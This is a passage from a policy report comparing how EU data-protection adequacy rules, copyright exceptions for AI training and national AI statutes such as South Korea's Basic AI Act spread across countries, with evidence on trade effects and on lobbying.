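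Ferracane and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2018, excluding trade inside the EU, and tested four definitions of digital trade. The narrowest covers electronics, telecoms and computer services, and the broadest also includes hotels, education and health. On average, adequacy was associated with about 6% more digital trade. When they separated the two American schemes from the other decisions, the schemes were associated with about 8% more. Their headline range is 6 to 14%. The 14% figure, which they treat as an upper bound, also comes from the American schemes, in a version of the model that allows for effects on trade among the other recognised countries.

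The study found no significant effect for countries with adequacy other than the United States. This may reflect a lack of data, since most of these countries trade little with the EU and each gained the status only once. On the narrowest definition, the estimate is a gain of 1.5%, with a margin of error from a loss of about 8% to a gain of about 11%, so a modest benefit for a country like New Zealand remains possible. The American result is also somewhat uncertain, because it lost significance in one test with a different trade database and regained it when the model allowed for delayed effects.

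Recognised countries also seemed to trade about 13% more with one another, but only when the calculation included the American schemes. The increase was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method of estimating the margin of error.

The gravity model can't show what happened to one country's total digital trade, so Ferracane and colleagues used synthetic controls for Argentina and New Zealand. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of similar countries without adequacy, chosen so that its digital trade tracks the country's before the adequacy decision. They drew Argentina's control from Spanish-speaking Latin America and New Zealand's from English-speaking countries in the Indo-Pacific. After 2003, Argentina's total digital trade grew no faster than its control's. Its trade with other recognised countries did grow faster, but almost all of the difference came from trade with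 the United States. New Zealand's total rose somewhat above its control's, with a small lead in trade with the United States. Trade with the EU itself didn't respond in Argentina and rose only marginally in New Zealand.

These results fit poorly with the idea that governments adopt European rules because they benefit from doing so. The country with the clearest gain is the one that did not pass a European-style law. Governments also could not have learned from the trade results, because the Commission had made all 15 decisions by 2021 and Ferracane and colleagues still found "a surprising lack of empirical analysis" two years later. Governments must have acted because they expected to benefit, faced pressure from exporters or wanted to belong to the group.

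### Market power, bargaining and the treaty

In Anu Bradford's account of the Brussels effect, the EU regulates for itself, and foreign companies comply because they cannot afford to leave its market, so the EU does not need to negotiate. Companies that find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere may then press their own governments to adopt it. Bradford lists market size as one of five conditions for the effect.

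Schwartz argues that the EU's data rules spread through negotiation. He accepts that the power to block data transfers gives the Commission leverage, but finds that it has used that leverage flexibly, in separate talks with each partner. Japan applied for recognition of its national law, while the United States obtained a voluntary scheme for individual companies. Schwartz also stresses that European law appealed to lawmakers abroad on its merits, and that a single law covering both public and private bodies is easy to copy. The United States has separate privacy rules for banks, hospitals and video shops, so it offers no comparable template.

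The adequacy decisions support Schwartz's account over Bradford's. A purely unilateral system would not have produced Japan's extra rules for European data, or a scheme that only some American companies joined. But the two sides did not negotiate as equals. New Zealand changed its statute to satisfy the Commission, and the Court twice annulled what the Commission had agreed with the United States. Bradford's account still fits better where the rules spread in practice, through companies that apply the GDPR worldwide without any government asking them to.

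Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar in Oslo, thinks both accounts give too little weight to the Council of Europe. He calls its influence the Strasbourg effect and thinks its treaty, Convention 108, is the better way to spread data protection. Joining the convention gives a state a voice in its development, which the state does not get by submitting its law for an adequacy assessment. The Council's later convention on AI is also a treaty open to states outside Europe.

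The evidence on the treaty's effects is less encouraging. Uruguay joined in 2013, a year after its adequacy decision, and Argentina joined 16 years after its own, so neither country can have gained European recognition by joining. In the gravity model, membership of the treaty system had no significant association with digital trade. A modernised version, Convention 108+, opened for signature in 2018 and brings the treaty closer to the GDPR, for example by requiring data breaches to be reported. It could have taken effect after five years, in October 2023, with 38 ratifications, but it had fewer by then.

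Joining Convention 108 can also help a country obtain an adequacy decision. Under the GDPR's preamble, the Commission should take account of a country's accession to the treaty when it assesses adequacy.

### Japan and Singapore

Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, tests the channels more closely. She listed 28 provisions of European data protection law, such as a right of access and an independent regulator, and recorded when each first appeared in Japan's and Singapore's rules. The table shows how many new European provisions she counted in each period.

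| | First rules | Second stage | By 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 (by 2005) | 12 (by 2016) | 2 |
| Singapore | 4 (2002 code) | 3 (by 2013) | 2 |

Zhang concludes that Japan converged through socialisation, meaning long contact with European institutions. Japan joined the OECD in 1964. Masao Horibe, who sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's 1980 guidelines, later helped draft Japan's law and chaired its privacy commission. He said openly that Japan had drawn on European rules. In this report's terms, this is a mixture of learning and emulation.

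The dates are at least as consistent with Japan changing its law to gain access to European data. It adopted most of the European elements in a reform passed while it was negotiating a trade agreement with the EU, and Zhang reports that it created its privacy commission partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria. Adequacy brings access to data, a reward from a stronger body, so the channel would be coercion, even if the word sounds too harsh for a negotiation between friendly governments. Zhang looked for aid, investment, fines and trade restrictions as incentives, so her categories left no obvious place for access to data.

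She finds evidence of competition in Singapore. Hong Kong, its closest rival as a trading centre, had a privacy ordinance from 1996. In 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee complained that the country's voluntary e-commerce code had ignored the EU directive's rule on data transfers, and warned that this could put local businesses at a disadvantage. The committee's new code, also voluntary, included that rule. When Parliament passed a binding law in 2012, the government justified it as strengthening Singapore's position as "a trusted business hub". These statements are good evidence of motive because they come from the officials involved. But Singapore legislated 16 years after Hong Kong, so the competitive pressure can't have been urgent. Singapore was not among the 15 jurisdictions that the Commission had recognised by 2021.

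Part of the gap between the two countries' scores comes from Zhang's scoring method. She counts consent and security duties as European elements in Japan's first private-sector law but not in Singapore's 2002 code. She also treats Convention 108 as an EU instrument, although it belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate body. Purpose limits and security duties were in Sweden's Data Act before the EU had any data protection law, and they were also in the OECD guidelines that Japan helped to write. Breach notification, which she counts in both countries, began with a California law that took effect in 2003. A government may therefore have adopted any of these rules without copying the EU.

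Interviews with officials, regulators, activists and companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America suggest a similar mixture of channels. The GDPR seems to have spread because the EU's market was attractive, the EU was a credible enforcer, and the regulation arrived when many governments wanted a privacy law. Some governments copied it on their own initiative, and others changed their laws in pursuit of adequacy. International bodies appeared to play a limited part, which counts against Bygrave's view. But the interviews excluded countries that the research organisation Freedom House ranks as "not free", including China, where lawmakers borrowed much of the GDPR's consumer protection but rejected its premise that privacy is a fundamental right.

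### Did small states' rules need a larger sponsor?

This history seems to support the claim that rules from small jurisdictions spread worldwide only after a treaty or a large market adopts them. Before 1981 the governments that followed Hesse and Sweden were mainly European, including West Germany in 1977 and France in 1978. Laws on every continent now contain the parts of the Swedish act that the treaty and the directive adopted. The act's licence requirement, which neither adopted, spread only to a few nearby countries. Breach notification spread similarly. Other US states copied California's law on their own, but Japan and Singapore adopted the duty only after European drafters had done so.

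Hong Kong is a partial exception because it based its ordinance on the OECD guidelines before the EU directive took effect. The guidelines are not binding and offer no market access. According to Zhang, Japan's first data protection law for the private sector also drew mainly on them. Endorsement by a respected international body was enough in these cases, though both governments also cared about trade with Europe. The claim is sounder if "treaty" includes non-binding instruments such as these guidelines.

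It is harder to show that the sponsor was necessary. The licence may have failed to spread because it was a poor rule for an age of cheap computers, in which case the treaty's drafters only recognised this early. Hesse was also not an ordinary small jurisdiction, since it belonged to one of Europe's largest economies and officials in Bonn were ready to listen to its commissioners. No comparable rule was equally useful but lacked a sponsor, so the effect of sponsorship can't be separated from the effect of usefulness.

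Sponsorship also took away the pioneers' control over their own rules. Sweden joined the EU in 1995 and had to apply the directive like every other member. Before the EU formally approved the directive, the Swedish government appointed a committee to recommend how to implement it and to revise the Data Act completely. The committee proposed an entirely new act in 1997 (Öman 2004, *Implementing Data Protection in Law*).

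## Copyright exceptions for machine learning and competition for investment

Data protection laws spread with help from a treaty and because countries that adopted them could gain access to European data. Copyright exceptions for machine learning have had little help of either kind. *Research Exceptions in Comparative Copyright* (Flynn, Schirru and colleagues, 2022) explains that international copyright treaties have always allowed exceptions for research but have never required them. The United States has come closest to promoting such exceptions abroad, by bringing its flexible "fair use" rule to a few countries through trade agreements. If many governments adopt these exceptions anyway, the most likely reason is that they want AI companies to invest at home and fear losing them to countries that already have an exception.

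### Why training a model can infringe copyright

Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying. It arises automatically and typically lasts until 70 years after the author's death. To train a model, a developer downloads works, cleans them, stores them as a dataset and runs them through the model to adjust its parameters. The US Copyright Office has concluded that both assembling the dataset and training on it involve the right to make copies, as Rosati (2025) notes in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*. A developer that copies protected works therefore needs either a licence from the owners or an exception in the law.

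Avoiding protected works when training AI models is hard. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares a public-domain collection of 12.4 million captioned images with a collection of 5 billion gathered from the web, about 400 times as many.

An exception removes liability only for the copying it covers. A company can still infringe copyright if its model's output is too close to a protected work. Researchers have made language models reproduce books word for word, though Peukert thinks this rarely reduces authors' sales. Extracting the first Harry Potter novel would take at least 17 minutes and cost about $30, while a used copy costs less than $2. Most exceptions cover "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Rosati argues that mining is only one part of training and that no existing exception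 covers the whole process.

### Five exceptions compared

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows a work to be used for any purpose other than letting someone "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed" in it. The exception covers running a program that counts the words in a novel, for example, but not reading the novel for pleasure. It does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

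Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis". This includes using a computer program to extract information from works and using works as examples to improve a program, such as one that recognises images. Section 29A of the UK's copyright act, added in 2014, covers computer analysis for non-commercial research. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right.

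| Exception | Commercial use | Lawful access | Opt-out for owners | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes | Not a condition in the article | No | The article is silent |
| Singapore, section 244 | Yes | Required | No | No |
| UK, section 29A | No | Required | No | No |
| EU, Article 3 | Only scientific research by listed institutions | Required | No | No |
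| EU, Article 4 | Yes | Required | Yes | Yes |

Singapore's exception gives developers the most freedom from contract restrictions. Howes (2024), in *Can the UK Become Competitive on Text-and-Data Mining for AI?*, reads the act as voiding any term of use that conflicts with the exception, including a website's ban on mining. Stephens, a blogger who sides with rights holders, thinks that individually negotiated contracts can still forbid it (*AI Training and Nurturing Cultural Industries in Asia*). The exception also protects a developer who did not know that its source was unlawful. According to Chee (2026), in *No need to destroy books in Singapore*, developers may keep the legally obtained books they train on, whereas some developers overseas have destroyed theirs to support a fair use defence.

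Publishers in Singapore can still charge for works they put behind digital locks. CEPA reports that technology companies wanted access to these works, but the government refused and encouraged both sides to make licensing deals.

EU courts have differed on how an owner can opt out. Courts in the Netherlands and Hungary have suggested that a proper reservation uses robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. A Hamburg court indicated that a sentence in ordinary language should also be enough, since crawlers can now interpret it. It is also unsettled whether the owner must prove that the reservation was adequate or the developer must prove that it was not. The Hamburg case concerned LAION, the organisation behind the 5 billion captioned images, which the court accepted as a research organisation under Article 3. Owners cannot opt out of that article, and research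 organisations may work with companies. Rosati warns that commercial developers could use such partnerships to avoid the opt-out.

### How Japan's guidance narrowed its exception

Article 30-4 is so broad that its effect depends on how officials and judges read it. Hays (2024), in *AI Training and Copyright Infringement*, reports that the 2024 guidance on AI from Japan's copyright office treats training as generally harmless to authors' economic interests, but with limits where a model "overlearns" and outputs protected material. The exception does not apply if a developer deliberately trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, because people will enjoy that expression. It also does not cover copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because the copy replaces a sale. The guidance warns developers against knowingly collecting works from pirate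 sites, because doing so makes them more likely to be liable if the model later infringes.

The guidance does not bind the courts. Three of Japan's largest newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, have sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo, and their cases may show how much the exception covers. The economy ministry has advised companies to respect copyright when they collect data, and another government report encouraged developers to make paid agreements with copyright owners. Japan still has one of the broadest exceptions in the world, but its government now encourages developers to license some uses that the text of the exception appears to allow for free.

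### Who adopted an exception, and who refused

A 2009 amendment to Japan's copyright law, in force from 2010, allowed copying for computer analysis of large numbers of works. Article 30-4 later absorbed it. The table shows the main steps since then, including proposals and refusals as well as adoptions.

| Year | Adopted | Proposed, stalled or refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Japan: copying for computer analysis | |
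| 2014 | UK: non-commercial research | |
| 2018 | Japan: Article 30-4, in force from 2019 | |
| 2019 | EU: Articles 3 and 4. Switzerland: scientific research, including by companies, in force from 2020 | |
| 2021 | Singapore: section 244 | South Korea: bill introduced but not passed |
| 2022 | Israel: justice ministry opinion, not a statute | UK: exception for any purpose announced |
| 2023 | | UK: plan dropped |
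| 2024 | | Hong Kong and UK: consultations on commercial exceptions |
| 2025 | | Australia: exception ruled out. India: compulsory licence proposed |
| 2026 | | UK: report to Parliament on four options. Singapore: consultation on its own rules |

All the statutes in the middle column predate November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Israel's justice ministry acted just afterwards, but it only issued an opinion that the existing fair use rule permits mining of lawfully accessed works. By December 2025, only three of the 14 jurisdictions in Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2025) provided clear legal grounds for some form of AI training. The EU counts as one adopter here because the directive obliged its member states to follow.

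### What lawmakers gave as their reasons

Most early adopters linked their exceptions to their own technology industries. A Japanese government report tied the reform to industry's hopes of creating value by analysing large volumes of information. Edwin Tong, then Singapore's second minister for law, told Parliament in 2021 that the exception supported "Singapore's efforts to grow our Artificial Intelligence and technology sectors". Hong Kong's 2024 consultation paper justified a similar exception by its benefits in "driving and boosting the development of AI technology and industry".

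None of these statements mentions a country that would otherwise have received the investment. They are consistent with competition, but also with a government changing its law because it wanted an AI industry, whether or not other governments had changed theirs.

The EU's general exception was added after the Commission's 2016 proposal, which covered only research organisations. The Council, which represents member states, proposed an exception for everyone else that member states could choose to adopt and rightsholders could opt out of. The final directive made it mandatory for member states. The directive's preamble gives three reasons: people were mining works outside science, legal uncertainty was holding them back, and licensing markets needed protection. *AI and data mining*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, presents the exception as a partial remedy for Europe's disadvantage against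 the United States and Japan.

Foreign rivals feature much more in the British debate. According to Rosati, the recent reform debate started from the worry that section 29A puts the UK at a disadvantage to other legal systems, including the EU's. Howes, who works for a think tank for entrepreneurs, offered Japan, Singapore and the EU as competitive models. Public First claims in *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses* that the UK has already fallen behind the same three. Industry lobbyists in Malaysia often cite Singapore, according to Stephens. Most of these comparisons came from people pressing governments to change the law, who had reason to make the threat from abroad look serious.

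### What happened once authors organised

The UK has tried twice to widen its exception. In 2022 the government announced that it would allow mining for any purpose, with no opt-out. Rights holders complained, and in 2023 the science minister halted the plan. In December 2024 the government consulted on a narrower version, modelled on the EU's Article 4, which would let rights holders opt out and might make developers disclose more about their training data. The consultation received over 11,500 responses, and well-known artists campaigned against the proposal. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, considered four options: leaving the law alone, strengthening copyright, a broad exception, and an exception with an opt-out. The accompanying *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* called the effect of existing law on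 the economy uncertain. Section 29A remained in force, and British courts had not applied it by mid-2025.

In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training. Amazon and Google had asked a Senate inquiry to ease the law on training, and earlier that year the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had asked whether to introduce an exception. In December the commission's final report recommended that the government wait, monitor and review (Ashurst, *AI and Copyright*). According to Lagonsin's *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (2026), the commission preferred licensing as the main route to creative works. The debate continues over how authors should share in the proceeds, and UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) set out one academic proposal in October 2026.

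South Korea has a fair use rule, but its courts have applied it rarely and narrowly. A bill on text and data mining introduced in 2021 had not passed by 2025, and a 2023 government guide encouraged developers to pay for works before training on them. The three main broadcasters have sued Naver, the country's largest search company, for training AI models on their news. Copyright industries contribute nearly 10% of South Korea's GDP, compared with about 5% in Singapore, which may help explain why copyright owners' objections have been harder to override in South Korea.

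Hong Kong's proposal would allow commercial text and data mining, with more safeguards than Singapore's exception. Developers would need lawful access and would have to keep a public record of the works they used. Copyright owners could opt out, and the exception would not apply where a licensing scheme already existed. The public was sceptical, and as of 2025 observers did not expect legislation before 2026. Malaysia had no exception in 2025, despite lobbying for one.

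Singapore itself has reopened the question. In January 2026 the Singapore Academy of Law published recommendations for reforming section 244. In August the law ministry and the intellectual property office asked for views on training and authors' rights (Chee, 2026, *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?*). The consultation closed on 5 November. The government might still widen the exception, but the consultation's topics suggest that authors now have more influence than in 2021, when section 244 passed.

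### Payment instead of an exception

Some governments want developers to have the data but pay for it. Under a compulsory or statutory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse permission, but developers owe a fee that a public body sets. In December 2025 an expert committee convened by India's commerce ministry proposed such a licence for all lawfully accessed works. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they sold a product, and a central body would distribute the money. India's main technology industry association dissented and asked for a mining exception instead. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would let authors object to the use of their works in commercial training and require developers to pay for the works they use. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies.

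Peukert's study for the European Parliament makes the economic case for a statutory licence. He distinguishes the works that already exist from the works that authors have yet to make. Paying for old works produces no more of them, but if authors expect no return, they may publish fewer new ones, and AI systems then become less useful as their data ages. His model puts the value of AI to its users as:

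A = σ^γ · D · μ^m, where μ is the smaller of F / (λD) and 1

D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share that developers may use. F is the number of new works in each period, and λ is the rate at which old works lose their value as information. μ equals 1 if new works fully replace what goes out of date; otherwise μ falls below 1, and so does A. The exponent γ sets how much missing works matter, and m sets how much freshness matters.

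In an example with invented numbers, γ is 1.5 and m is 0.5. If a free exception discourages authors, so that new works replace only 80% of those that go stale, AI loses about 11% of its value. If owners also opt out a fifth of existing works, the loss grows to 36%. A statutory licence avoids both losses because it keeps every work available and pays for new ones, but the fee raises prices for users and the scheme costs money to run. Peukert therefore ranks a statutory licence at least as high as the alternatives, and an exception with an opt-out, which is the EU's rule, last.

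Some evidence supports the assumption that authors will cut back. Four studies of stock photography sites found that contributions fell by roughly 20% after the sites allowed AI training or AI-made images. Photographers on those sites may not resemble novelists or newspapers, and none of the studies could show that lost income was the cause. The basic model also takes developers' retraining decisions as given, so it does not account for a company that responds to a national fee by training in another country.

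Stephens calls compulsory licensing a form of expropriation because owners lose control over both the price and how others use their work. He would leave licensing to the market, where deals already exist. Peukert counts at least $300 million worth of deals by September 2025, but replies that individual bargaining favours large owners and that tracing smaller ones is expensive. In one estimate, clearing rights cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the works.

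### Competition, learning or emulation

If competition drove the spread, governments would adopt an exception soon after their direct rivals did, and opposition from organised authors would not stop them. The timing fits the first prediction fairly well. Korea's bill came two years after Japan's exception took effect. Singapore, Hong Kong's long-standing rival as a business centre, passed its exception three years before Hong Kong proposed one. The UK government proposed a commercial exception in 2022, when the EU, Japan and Singapore already had one.

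The second prediction fails. Britain, Korea and Hong Kong were all under pressure to follow, but by the latest reports none had passed a commercial exception. Australia and India had as much reason to compete for AI investment, but Australia refused an exception and India turned to a payment scheme. Competition seems to have put exceptions on the agenda but to have been too weak to overcome organised opposition. The early adopters met less resistance because text and data mining was still a technical subject. Japan has powerful publishers and a large anime industry, yet it passed Article 30-4, an exception so broad that it would probably be hard to pass today.

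This may only be a pause, since legislatures are slow and Hong Kong's plan may yet pass. Governments may also be competing in other industries. Korea and India, for example, export films and music, and weaker copyright might cost them more there than it would gain them in AI.

Learning from results explains little of the spread, because there were almost no results to study when the exceptions passed. Governments learned more from each other's drafting. Britain's 2024 plan borrowed the EU's opt-out and the AI Act's ideas on disclosure, and Hong Kong's plan combined Singapore's commercial scope with an opt-out like Europe's. In Weyland's terms, exceptions spread as a principle that each government redesigned, and few copied a complete model. Governments could also have learned from the politics, since ministers elsewhere saw what happened in Britain in 2023. That would fit Gilardi's finding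 that policymakers watch how reforms affect the politicians behind them, but there is no direct evidence that Australian or Korean ministers learned from Britain's experience.

Under emulation, countries would follow peers with similar legal traditions. Israel fits this pattern because it has an American-style fair use rule. Britain mostly does not, because its reformers compared it with Japan and the EU as well as Singapore, and only Singapore's legal system derives from Britain's. Coercion played little part in these decisions, although in September 2026 the United States urged G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work.

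### Do permissive countries produce more AI?

Advocates of exceptions often cite Peukert's estimates that countries with permissive copyright laws produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones. His conference paper *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares countries on research publications, open-source projects, patents and new companies. In an article for CEPA, he explains that he sorted countries into three tiers. Green countries, such as the United States, Japan and the UK, have broad exceptions. Yellow countries, including most of the EU, allow mining with restrictions, and red countries, including most of South America, allow little more than quoting excerpts. He compared the tiers using linear regression, controlling for income, population and R&D spending.

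This design can show that permissive countries have more AI activity, but not that copyright law is the reason. The green tier includes the United States, which leads the world in AI for many reasons besides fair use, such as its universities and venture capital. A strong AI industry could also lead to permissive copyright law, because more companies would lobby for an exception.

The tiers are also a poor guide to what companies may do. The study rates the UK green, or permissive, although the UK's exception excludes commercial use and British campaigners complain that the law is too strict. This is probably because the colours come from Flynn and colleagues' world map, which grades laws by whether they allow non-commercial academic mining. Laws at the red end of that map include Argentina's, which permits extracts of up to 1,000 words or eight bars of music. A map of academic freedom suits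 a study of research papers much better than a study of patents and start-ups. The evidence on academic output is somewhat better. Flynn and colleagues cite two earlier studies of several dozen countries over time, which suggest that more open exceptions are associated with more published research.

Peukert is more cautious in his later study for the European Parliament, where he calls the relationship a correlation and acknowledges that it is difficult to separate copyright law from other differences between countries. He puts the advantage at about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new ventures, but does not state whether that is per month or per year. A 38% gap would take a little over five years to open at half a percentage point a month, and about 65 years at half a point a year.

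Douzenis repeats both figures without these qualifications, and without naming the study they come from, in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics. The article summarises Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026), which compares seven Asia-Pacific economies and finds that those with flexible rules tend to do better in AI research. Seven economies are too few to separate the effect of copyright from other influences, and Douzenis acknowledges that legal flexibility is not enough on its own. Neither the article nor the report's page names a client who paid for the work.

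Other studies in the debate have clearer sponsors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), which covers the UK. CCIA reports that investment in AI-related mining would be 17 to 38% lower without an exception (this 38% is a different figure from the one cited earlier). The estimate draws on a survey in which 66% of respondents said some projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected mining and the UK did not. People who want a change in the law have an incentive to give that answer. CCIA's European arm and Google paid for Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, which estimates the value of the EU's commercial exception. With funding from Meta, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a fair compromise in *The Battle for Data*, although he expects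 it to produce less growth than an unrestricted exception.

Three publishers' associations have funded research too, hiring the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review the CCIA study, Public First's study for Microsoft and a third by the Centre for British Progress. The reviewers found that none of the studies showed net growth for the UK from a broad exception, according to News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics'* (2026). They objected that the studies treated copyright as the main limit on AI growth, ahead of skills, computing capacity, energy and land, and left out the effects on creative industries and the growing market for licences, according to Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026). Malaysia provides some support for the first objection. Investors have put large sums into data centres in Johor, across the causeway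 from Singapore, even though Singapore has the exception and Malaysia does not. However, data centres are built where land and power are cheap, and much of their work is running models rather than training them, so Johor is weak evidence of where companies choose to train.

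## National AI statutes and the borrowing of templates

Governments that wanted a copyright exception could choose among several short provisions, and most redesigned the one they chose. A general AI statute has dozens of articles, and governments drafting one in 2024 had an obvious text to copy in the EU's AI Act, published that July.

### Statutes and bills in late 2026

Four governments in East and South-East Asia have general AI statutes in force. Several in Latin America and Africa have bills.

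| Jurisdiction | Text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Framework act, passed December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Japan | Promotion act, passed May 2025 | In force, without penalties |
| Taiwan | Basic act, passed December 2025 | In force |
| Vietnam | AI law, passed December 2025 | In force since March 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024, still in the Chamber of Deputies |
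| Chile | Government bill of May 2024 | Before Congress, without the new government's support |
| Colombia | Government bill of July 2025 | Lapses by June 2027 at the latest if Congress does not pass it |
| Kenya | Senate bill of February 2026 | In committee at the end of July |
| Nigeria | Digital economy bill of November 2025 | In committee at the end of July |

The four statutes have little in common. Japan's law directs the government to promote AI research and use, and calls on companies to cooperate. Taiwan's law sets out principles and calls for a classification of AI risks, which followed in 2026 as a non-binding framework. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. Korea's law combines a plan for promoting the industry with duties on companies.

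Of the remaining bills, Brazil's has come furthest. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and first needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). It was still a bill on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Colombia's bill sorts AI systems by level of risk much as the EU does, but Colombian bills lapse if they do not pass within two legislative years. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and a Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect the government to try again, because it gives priority to commercialising AI.

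### What twenty jurisdictions took from the EU

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study of twenty AI middle powers is the most detailed evidence on what these governments adopted. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites using the same list of search terms. They accepted only original legal and policy texts. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed a risk specific to such models. Loss of human control over an AI system and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. The researchers excluded defence rules, court judgments and companies' voluntary commitments.

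The researchers found 101 documents that qualified. From these they copied out all 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They coded each provision for details such as who had to act, at what stage and with what legal force. They also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where a completed search had found nothing, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. Anthropic's Claude models proposed the codes for about four fifths of these 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

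Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. Of those 85, the EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. A third of all 382 are recommendations from bodies that cannot enforce them. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provisions but name only nine. France and Germany are among them because their binding rules come directly from the EU.

Brazil's 18 provisions come from a criminal law, an electoral resolution and a resolution by the council that governs its courts, not from its AI bill. The council's resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Japan's promotion act and Taiwan's basic act add nothing to the count of binding provisions, presumably because neither singles out general-purpose AI or its particular risks.

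The EU's act classifies AI in two ways. It lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and regulates the systems that companies build for them. It also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Schwab and colleagues found that some jurisdictions outside the EU had adopted the high-risk category, but none in their sample had adopted the category of general-purpose models by name. Governments more often define generative AI, which accounts for 27 of the 52 definitions in the study, compared with eight for general-purpose AI.

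Timing may explain part of this. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained the list of high-risk uses, but the rules on general-purpose models came later in the negotiations, so a government that started from the proposal would not have seen them. Usefulness may explain more, because every country has employers and banks that use AI to make decisions, while few have a company that trains large models.

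Schwab and colleagues warn that they built their framework partly from the AI Act, along with texts from the OECD and the G7. The EU's high score therefore partly reflects the framework's origins. To reduce this bias, they set a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does and accepted definitions that cover only generative AI. When they repeated the main analysis without the twelve documents that qualified only through such a definition, the pattern became slightly stronger.

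The warning matters even more for research on copying. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but the researchers chose those subjects in advance, so this agreement is weak evidence that anyone followed the EU. The study also covers only a single date, so it can show that laws are similar, but not which came first or why they are similar. The sample does not include Vietnam or Colombia and is not representative of middle powers in general.

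### What Korea took from abroad

Korea's first AI bill dates from July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, and the National Assembly eventually merged 19 bills into the law it passed on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then Korean officials knew the European text well. In April 2024 the science ministry convened experts to review the AI Act while urging the Assembly to pass Korea's own bill, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*.

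The Korean act has three sets of duties. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and must label deepfakes clearly. Operators of high-impact AI, which covers areas such as health care, energy, hiring, credit and student assessment, must manage risks, explain results, protect users and keep a person in charge. They must also make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Developers of "high-performance" AI, which the ministry defines by the computation used in training, have safety duties.

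Commentators disagree about how closely South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU's AI Act. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the law follows the EU's act and a Colorado law on high-risk AI. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, writes that many people abroad expected the law to echo the EU's approach, but it did not. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), a Korean article on the act and social security, describes a mixture of a European model centred on rights and an American one centred on industry, with more weight on industry.

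The list of sensitive uses in Korea's act resembles the EU's, but Korea did not copy the EU's list of banned practices, and its penalties are far lighter. A company pays at most 30 million won (about $20,300), and only if it ignores an order to correct a breach, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is 0.003% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the levels at which a foreign operator must appoint a local representative. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

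Korea's first amendment to its Basic AI Act also concerned promoting AI. In July 2026 the government approved a decree to carry out the amendment. The decree covers priority for AI products in public procurement, support for start-ups and help for groups with poor access to AI, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

### Where Korea's 10^26 came from

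The act left the computation threshold to a government decree, so the science ministry set it. The two foreign precedents were the EU's 10^25 operations and the 10^26 in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above that level to report to the federal government.

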